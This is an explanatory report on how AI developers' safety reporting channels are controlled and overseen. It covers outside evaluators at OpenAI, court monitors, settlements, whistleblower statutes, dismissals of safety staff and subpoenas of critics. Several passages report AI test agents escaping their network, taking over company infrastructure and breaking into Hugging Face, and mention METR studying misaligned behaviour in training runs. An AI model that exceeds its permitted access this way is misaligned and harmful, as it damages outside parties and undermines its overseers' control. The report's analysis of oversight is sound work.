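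Sam Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can read at least some of those messages and can usually question colleagues without permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main complaint.

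METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), and can choose its own priorities within that run. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, thezvi reports. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

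OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. An outside organisation handling some of the company's most valuable secrets does need some restrictions, but these terms fall well short of employee-like access, and OpenAI could have described them as a first step towards Altman's pledge.

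They are still better than what evaluators had before. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". Apollo can now publish its own reports and disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI keeps much of the power to decide what the public learns, but it is less able to use that power unnoticed. A larger omission, according to thezvi, is that none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

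### What a settlement or court order can impose

A government can demand changes inside a company as part of a settlement. In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig settled US Justice Department allegations that they had favoured temporary visa holders over American applicants for some jobs. The case did not concern AI safety. According to Thubron's *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million over allegations it favored visa holders*, OpenAI must pay $1.2 million in civil penalties and set up a $2 million fund for back pay. It must also train staff, revise its employment policies, and submit to monitoring and reporting requirements. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

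A similar settlement about safety could require OpenAI to rewrite its *Raising Concerns Policy*, train managers to handle reports, and send the government regular figures. Compliance would still receive and investigate the reports, so the government would gain information and some influence over the rules without taking over the channel.

Courts have stronger tools, including injunctions and consent orders. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys can be held in contempt. A judge may grant a temporary injunction before trial if waiting would cause too much harm. A consent order contains terms that the parties negotiated and a judge approved. Companies often accept one without admitting wrongdoing, and it can cover internal procedures in far more detail than a judge would want to after a trial. A company that violates a consent order can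 also be held in contempt, whereas if it breaks an ordinary private settlement, the other side usually has to get a court to enforce the contract before contempt is possible.

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook became a court order that required the company to create an independent privacy committee on its board and accept an outside assessor. If an incident compromised the data of 500 or more users, Facebook had to document it and send the documentation to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it. The company could no longer choose whether to tell the regulator about such incidents. The FTC could seek similar terms from OpenAI or Anthropic if its current investigations lead to a case.

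A court can also appoint a monitor, whose powers depend on the order. Monitors usually read documents, interview staff, recommend changes, and report to the judge or a government agency, while the company pays. They rarely run any part of the business, but a receiver can take it over. California's Unfair Competition Law expressly lets judges appoint a receiver, though doing so at a solvent company of OpenAI's size would be extraordinary.

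### The cruise company that kept control of its investigators

The case of Carnival, the cruise company, shows that moving control of a reporting channel can be difficult even with a monitor in place. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on a ship belonging to its subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines told British authorities that the crew was illegally dumping oily waste at sea. Senior engineers tried to cover up the dumping. Princess pleaded guilty, and in 2017 a federal judge in Florida put it on probation for five years. The court-supervised compliance plan applied across Carnival's cruise lines and included a system for crew to report environmental violations. A court-appointed monitor reviewed how the company handled reports and investigations.

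Managers continued to interfere. In 2019 the company admitted violating probation. One violation was sending teams to prepare ships for the outside inspections without telling the court. The monitor and an outside auditor also repeatedly found the company's internal investigations inadequate. The Justice Department said that investigators could not freely decide the scope of their inquiries and that management had affected and delayed their draft reports.

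In January 2022 Princess admitted a further violation by failing to establish an independent investigative office. It paid another $1 million, and Carnival had to make the office answer directly to a committee of its board. Crew members had a reporting system and a monitor was watching it, but getting the investigators out of management's control took almost five years and another court case.

An AI company could follow the same pattern even if it gave every report to a monitor. It could tell its own investigators to examine only how one agent escaped, and not who had approved the test.

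### What California and LASST want

California's lawsuit asks for money, an injunction, and the abatement (removal) of what the state calls a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. News coverage mentions no request for a monitor or a new reporting channel. An order to monitor test agents properly would leave OpenAI in control of its reporting channel, but it would give the court a reason to ask for incident records if another agent escaped.

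The state named the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as a defendant along with the corporation. That could affect who controls the channel, because the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A settlement could, for instance, give the committee its own staff and require Compliance to send it every report about an escaped agent. Nothing suggests that the parties are discussing this. Such a settlement would build on the 2025 undertakings and correct their main weakness, which is that the people who can halt a release have no independent source of information.

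LASST's request is much narrower. It asks the court to bar OpenAI from accessing computer systems without authorisation, including through its agents, and seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, alleges a breach of California's anti-hacking law and relies on a statute that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm by itself. LASST must show that it has a right to sue, since the agents did not attack it. It argues that it does because the attack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

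If LASST won, OpenAI would keep all five powers over its channel. But each report of a stray agent could then be evidence that OpenAI had violated a court order. OpenAI would have a strong reason to prevent escapes, and a new reason to worry about what employees wrote down after one. The court might also find an order merely to obey the hacking law too vague, and could instead order specific precautions, such as closing a test network's connection to the internet.

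As of late November 2026, no court appears to have changed who controls an AI developer's safety reporting channel. In California's case against OpenAI, International Business Times UK reported on 17 November that no court had yet ruled on whether the company had broken the law or created a public nuisance.

### Restricting a model instead of a channel

A government can also affect a safety investigation by restricting the model itself. In June 2026 the Trump administration cited national security in ordering Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to CNA.

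CNA's report does not mention foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so it is uncertain whether they lost access. They may have, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's country. If the June order worked the same way, a foreign safety researcher could have reported strange behaviour by Mythos 5 and then been unable to examine the model. Anthropic would have kept formal control of the investigation but lost some of the people qualified to carry it out. An order covering only customers abroad would not have had this effect.

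The order also took away part of Anthropic's control over a model's use. Anthropic accepts that the government should sometimes have that power. In a letter to California's governor on 15 October, it proposed that officials be able to ask a court to block a model if a review found a serious risk. It opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that shut down an entire model, preferring to disable a particular agent or customer's access. Under Anthropic's proposal, an engineer's report could help persuade a judge to stop a release, but only if it reached the people conducting the review.

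### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI reportedly plans to do so in 2027 or sooner. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company listed in the United States must have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

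Directors have considerable control over reports about accounting. An employee who thinks the company has hidden a loss can use a procedure that management doesn't design, and the board's audit committee can hire outside investigators. OpenAI's safety committee has more power to stop work than an audit committee does, but there is no comparable public guarantee that it can receive staff complaints and hire its own investigators.

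The engineer's report about a stray agent would not qualify as an accounting complaint, though it might if she also alleged that the company had left the cost of compensating victims out of its accounts. Many listed companies use a single hotline for every kind of complaint, so her report could arrive alongside accounting complaints, but that would not oblige the audit committee to act on it.

Listing also reduces a company's freedom to decide what to disclose. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, so an agent's attack on somebody else might not count. In July, OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own infrastructure and then broke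 into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to consider whether the episode was material.

Companies must also describe their risks to investors. Anthropic's registration statement for its planned offering contains more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic also warns in the statement that its governance may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors. If so, shareholders might have more success changing a safety channel through a lawsuit than through a vote.

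After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. In a 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson programme through which employees could raise concerns. Shareholders of a private company can also bring such a case, but a listed company usually has many more potential plaintiffs.

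### An order that sends every safety report to a monitor

If a judge orders the engineer's employer to send every safety report to a monitor within a day, the monitor receives her report and the attached log entries. The company keeps a copy because its staff still have to close the gap in the network. But it can no longer decide alone who reads her report, and it would have difficulty losing or rewriting the document unnoticed.

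The monitor could investigate only if the order also granted access to logs and staff. Without that access, the monitor could only read the engineer's account and ask the company about it, and managers could restrict the inquiry as they did at Carnival. The monitor would normally report to the judge and the state, so the website's operator might still hear nothing. The monitor also could not stop the tests. If the company refused to suspend them, the monitor or the state would have to ask the judge for an emergency order, and another agent might get out in the meantime.

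The company would lose the chance to fix a problem before outsiders heard about it, but it might gain a credible witness if a state later accused it of ignoring warnings. It would also want the order to exempt its lawyers' advice, or at least to specify that sending a document to the monitor does not waive privilege.

Staff would benefit mainly from having a reader whom their managers can't dismiss. But the engineer would lose some control over her words, which might end up in a report to the state. An anonymous reporter would need the order to forbid the monitor and the company from trying to identify her.

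The public might learn very little of what a monitor finds. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the public had no right to see a monitor's report on HSBC, a bank under supervision after money-laundering failures, even though the government had filed the report with a judge. The monitor had prepared it under an agreement between the bank and prosecutors. A report by a monitor whom a judge had appointed might be easier to obtain, but the company could still ask to redact trade secrets and security weaknesses.

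The phrase "every safety report" would also cause problems. OpenAI wants staff to raise most safety concerns in ordinary working conversations, and those concerns would never reach the monitor if the order covered only formal submissions. If the order covered automated alerts, the monitor would receive many false alarms.

A better order would cover written staff concerns and confirmed escapes, and would let the monitor read logs and interview employees without managers present. It could also require the company to suspend an affected test until someone outside the testing team had reviewed it. That would give someone outside the team part of the power to stop work, without requiring the monitor to run a research programme. The company would object that agents under test behave oddly all the time, and the judge would have to decide how many interruptions over harmless behaviour to accept to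 prevent another attack.

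## How staff who report are protected, and where protection stops

An employer in California can usually dismiss someone for any reason that the law does not forbid, or for no reason at all. If the invented engineer lost her job three weeks after reporting the stray agent, she would need a statute that made this particular dismissal illegal. To win a retaliation claim, she would normally have to show that:

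- the law protects people in her position;
- it protects reports on that subject;
- she reported to someone the law recognises as a recipient;
- the company punished her;
- her report helped to cause the punishment.

She has to establish all five. Even if she accurately warned of a serious danger, her claim can fail because of what she reported or whom she told, before a court considers why the company dismissed her.

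### California's two statutes

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of federal, state or local law, even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report to a government agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the statute protects her even if the person she told already knew about the violation.

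A danger can be legal, which makes it harder for an employee who reports it to claim protection. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers may well violate computer-crime law, so an employee who reports the break-in has a good argument for protection. But an agent that opens a public web page probably breaks no law, even if the network gap that let it do so could let a more capable agent do great damage.

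SB 53 added section 1107.1, which protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Information-security staff might qualify too, because they guard against the theft of model weights. That would help the engineer if her test machines stored weights. But a court could limit "covered employees" to the few people who assess catastrophic risks.

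SB 53 helps other employees indirectly, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the act's transparency rules. If the company promised closed test networks in its framework, the engineer could rely on that section without proving that she was a covered employee.

The act protects her only if it covers her employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Newer models have probably added companies to the list, but developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

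SB 53 sets a high threshold for protecting a covered employee who reports a danger but no violation. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short of it, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they came from separate incidents. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer broke its own rules under the act, so Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) go too far in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* when they write that the act protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

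Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, lists four recipients: the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, and another covered employee with authority to investigate. It doesn't cover a warning of danger sent to a newspaper or to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

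This list could also leave some internal reports unprotected, because a compliance officer who runs the hotline may be neither the engineer's superior nor a covered employee. A court would probably hesitate to rule that SB 53 requires a reporting channel without protecting the people who use it, but the law's wording doesn't settle the question.

LawAI found a clearer gap between the standards of belief. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause to claim protection. If she honestly suspects a looming catastrophe on thin evidence, and the company identifies and fires her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1 even though she used the channel properly.

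### Punishment, cause and remedy

Dismissal, demotion and pay cuts all count as punishment. California courts can also consider a series of smaller acts together, but the acts must have a real effect on the terms of the job. Managers who only stop inviting an engineer who reported a concern to meetings may be within the law.

The rules on causation favour the employee. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. It would have a strong defence if it had put her on a redundancy list a month before she reported the agent, but a weak one if it added her the day after her report and could cite only her "attitude".

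A covered employee can also ask a judge for an early injunction, which might return her to her job while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. Getting her job back early may matter more than compensation to someone who wants to keep working on the problem she reported.

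Lawyers disagree about whether SB 53 lets employees sue for damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees can. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for not providing compensatory and punitive damages. Section 1107.1 mentions only lawyers' fees and injunctions, but lets employees keep their remedies under other state laws. An employee who reported a violation can claim damages under the older law, but one who reported only a danger might have to sue for wrongful discharge and persuade the court that firing her violated a public policy expressed in SB 53.

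LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

### Reports about money

Two federal laws protect people who report financial wrongdoing. They can cover a safety problem if the company has deceived investors about it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to listed companies and their subsidiaries, so it already covers staff at Google and Meta. It protects an employee only if she reasonably believes she is reporting certain kinds of fraud or a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

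The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and at least six years to sue, and it also covers private companies. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it doesn't protect people who report only internally, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, was fired after telling senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not gone to the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

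Suppose the engineer's company had told investors that no agent had ever left its test network, and she knew that one had. If she told only her manager, as most companies would prefer, and the company then fired her, she would have no Dodd-Frank claim. On legal grounds alone, she should contact the SEC before her manager or on the same day.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It also covers colleagues and relatives of the person reporting, if the employer might punish them for the report. The Directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, under article 87 of that Act. The AI Office had already opened an encrypted line for anonymous tips in November 2025.

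To be protected, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report to an authority without telling her employer. She can also go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If she suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

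National laws can be broader than the directive, which covers only breaches of EU law. Ireland's law, which would normally apply to staff in Dublin, also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

### Five people who might report

The first four people in the table work or worked in California for an unlisted developer that is subject to SB 53. The table leaves out securities violations.

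| Person | Report inside the company | Report to a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, a covered employee | Protection for warnings of catastrophic danger and for suspected violations of law | The same, but warnings of danger must go to the attorney general or a federal authority |
| Product engineer, not a covered employee | Protection for suspected violations only | The same, at any government agency |
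| Contractor | Usually none, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee | Usually none, with the same exception |
| Former employee | A claim over reports made before leaving; doubtful protection for later ones | The same |
| EU-based employee | Protection for suspected breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The same, with no need to report internally first |

Leaving contractors unprotected is hard to justify. AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so a contractor may know more about a risk than most of the staff. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the act included contractors, and that its sponsor later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

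Retaliation law is poorly suited to protecting former employees because they no longer have a job to lose. A company that wants them to stay silent can use a contract instead.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose the shares they had already earned in the company's profits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms from its exit papers, and released most former staff from their promises.

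The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

An anonymous complaint to the SEC, which the Washington Post reported in July 2024, alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede people from telling the commission about a possible securities violation, and a confidentiality agreement can break that rule even if the company never enforces it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the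 non-disparagement terms, which concerned public criticism and were not the complaint's main subject. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case.

OpenAI's present policy reverses the alleged consent requirement but still forbids leaks to the press. California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. But an exit agreement could probably still stop a former researcher from criticising the company in a newspaper.

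### Dismissals and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on safety. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* adds that Kim accuses Ba of misrepresenting measurements to avoid audits required by EU rules. Neither company had commented when the articles were published.

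SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, so he depends on older law. This may explain why his complaint alleges he warned xAI that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. A court may have to decide whether predicting a violation counts as reporting one. The European allegation may help him less than it appears, because section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local law.

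Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, filed a similar lawsuit in November 2025. He alleged that the company fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. He has one advantage over most AI researchers because robots that could injure the people working beside them are a familiar subject in workplace-safety law.

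Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

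KJZZ mentions no lawsuit. If the three sued under California law, they would have a good argument that they were covered employees. But a private group such as METR or Redwood Research is not a protected recipient under either statute, so talking to outside researchers would not by itself protect them, even if they discussed only safety. Their case would be stronger if they showed that they had also raised a catastrophic danger or a violation with their superiors, and that this contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

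Federal trade-secret law would not give immunity to staff who disclose a trade secret to an outside evaluator. Its immunity covers disclosures made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dismissal at OpenAI, in January 2026. A senior safety executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The timing is some evidence, but messages showing who first proposed the dismissal, and when, would be much better. She would probably have to sue to get them.

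### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

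Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could take these reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay. The bill would also override employment contracts that send such disputes to private arbitration, where the public seldom learns of them. The bill would help the contractor in the table most, since that person now has almost no protection.

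The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Its supporters include 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November.

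*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce the protections in that Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### How a reporter's name comes out

Retaliation laws mostly help after an employer has learned who made a report. Many staff who report would prefer that their employer never found out, but legal demands make their identities harder to keep hidden. A state can ask for names directly, as Alabama did in its subpoena. In a lawsuit, the other side can find a name in an email or ask a manager under oath who raised the problem.

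The engineer may also have to testify. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse her from a valid subpoena, and she can't give misleading answers to protect the company or herself. Section 1102.5 protects employees who testify before a public body that is conducting an investigation, and California also forbids employers from punishing someone for obeying a subpoena to appear in court. These rules protect her job, but they don't prevent her colleagues from learning what she said.

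Company lawyers will probably help an employee prepare to give evidence, but they represent the company, which can decide to reveal what she told them, as *Upjohn* implies. They may offer to represent her as well, which saves money and works as long as her account agrees with the company's. If she remembers warning a vice-president about a test network and he doesn't, she needs her own lawyer, preferably before she gives evidence.

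Several tools can hide her name for a time:

| Tool | Who doesn't learn the name | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous company hotline | Everyone at the company | The details of the report point to her |
| California attorney general's hotline | Her employer and the public | The state's initial review ends, or she becomes a witness |
| Tip to the SEC through a lawyer | Her employer and, at first, the SEC | She claims an award, or the SEC must name her to a defendant |
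| Government's right to protect informers | The company the government is suing | A judge decides that the company needs the name to defend itself fairly |
| Protective order | The public | She testifies in open court |
| Confidentiality under the EU directive | Everyone except authorised staff | The law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case |

The statute that created the California attorney general's hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI seems slightly too harsh when it writes that the state's outside channels have no confidentiality requirement. Inside the company, SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid managers from trying to identify someone who used the anonymous channel. If only a small safety team can use that channel, the person may be easy to identify.

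Complete anonymity weakens a later retaliation claim. A company can't have fired an employee for reporting if it had no idea she made the report, so she would have to prove that someone at least suspected her. Once she sues, her employer learns who she is, even if a judge lets her use a false name in public documents.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A reporter's name can also be in someone else's files, and in a federal lawsuit a party's lawyers can subpoena outsiders without asking a judge first. In 2025, as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups, most of which had criticised the company or its restructuring. They included the Future of Life Institute, LASST, The Midas Project (a small watchdog) and Encode (an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53).

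In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private communications with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. California's legislature was considering SB 53 at the time. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against it as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

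OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. He said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk had funded them.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the requests better than others. A group's donors could help show whether Musk was behind a campaign. Its conversations with former employees about safety legislation are much less relevant to that question, and disclosing them could identify people who had spoken in confidence. OpenAI may have drafted the requests broadly because litigants often do, but former employees with something to report would have had reason to worry whatever its motive.

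Whistleblower law gave those former employees little help. It doesn't protect disclosures to advocacy groups, and asking a court opponent's allies for documents doesn't count as an employer retaliating against a worker. The groups had to fight the requests themselves, by arguing that the requests were irrelevant or violated the constitutional freedom of association. Calvin said that Encode had refused to hand over the documents.

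Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on social media. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Because he addressed the public, neither section 1102.5 nor Sarbanes-Oxley would have protected the post.

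## Whether the prospect of disclosure discourages reporting

Subpoenas and lawsuits can reach a safety report only if somebody wrote it. One argument against compelling disclosure is that it makes such reports rarer. The argument makes four claims:

1. Outsiders can use a written report against the company or its author.
2. Employees and managers foresee this.
3. They therefore write less, or send what they write through lawyers.
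4. As a result, the company learns less about its own dangers.

The evidence is strong that outsiders can use reports in court, fairly good on how lawyers respond, and much weaker on how engineers respond.

### Tumbler Ridge and the warning that managers overruled

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

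Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of internal deliberations at OpenAI. In June 2025 the company's automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence, and about a dozen employees examined them. Some thought OpenAI should tell the Canadian police, but others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for doing so. The company's leaders decided not to report the user.

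After the shooting, OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the suspect to the police but said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Its threshold for going to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police once they learned of the attack.

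British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that they allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that, according to the complaint, the reviewers concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, OpenAI's leadership refused, and the user carried on with a second account.

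The complaint describes the reviewers as more united than the Journal did. It would be harder to defend managers for overruling a unanimous recommendation than for settling a disagreement. Other lawsuits go further, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles politics and policy, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

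OpenAI has defended its decision not to alert the police by citing its threshold and the user's privacy, although Altman later apologised for it. The company had not yet answered British Columbia's complaint in court when Tom's Hardware reported on the case. The province also wants the court to make OpenAI produce the conversations, which the company had refused to show it.

The reviewers' recommendation matters in court because a negligence claim depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. A judge can admit an internal warning to show that the company received it, even if the warning would not be admissible as proof that the danger was real. A warning creates the most legal risk for the company once it reaches people who can act on it. In California, for example, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company generally has to show that an officer, director or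 managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger.

Knowing of a danger does not by itself make a company liable. OpenAI could argue that it had no legal duty to call the police about a user, and that this account looks more alarming now than it did in 2025, when staff reviewed it among all the others. A report can also help a company that acted on it, and it gives the employee who wrote it dated proof that she spoke up.

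California makes a similar argument about knowledge in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, which accuses OpenAI of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If other labs did identify it, they presumably hold similar warnings, and their lawyers can see that California is using OpenAI's against it.

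### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

Lawyers who handle computer intrusions have already changed what their clients put in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. After an attack, a lawyer often hires and supervises the investigators in the hope that privilege will protect their findings from disclosure.

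None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Many blamed court decisions such as the one against Capital One. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of cases before that ruling and in at most 25% after it. One investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

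When lawyers did want a report, they edited it closely. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several especially disliked written recommendations, because if an investigator listed nine repairs and the client made only three, a plaintiff could blame the next breach on the six it skipped.

Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without a report, security staff couldn't check their progress months later or use the findings to argue for a bigger budget. Lawyers who passed on technical advice sometimes garbled it. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the client had handled an incident well, so the worst failures could be the least documented. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough, but several disagreed.

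The researchers acknowledge that interviews like these can't establish how common a practice is. They did not speak to companies' own general counsel, and they suspect that some specialist lawyers exaggerate the risk of litigation because doing so keeps them in charge of the response. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also reports 69 expert interviews. These are probably the same interviews, since three of the four researchers are the same, although the team added an online workshop to validate its findings.

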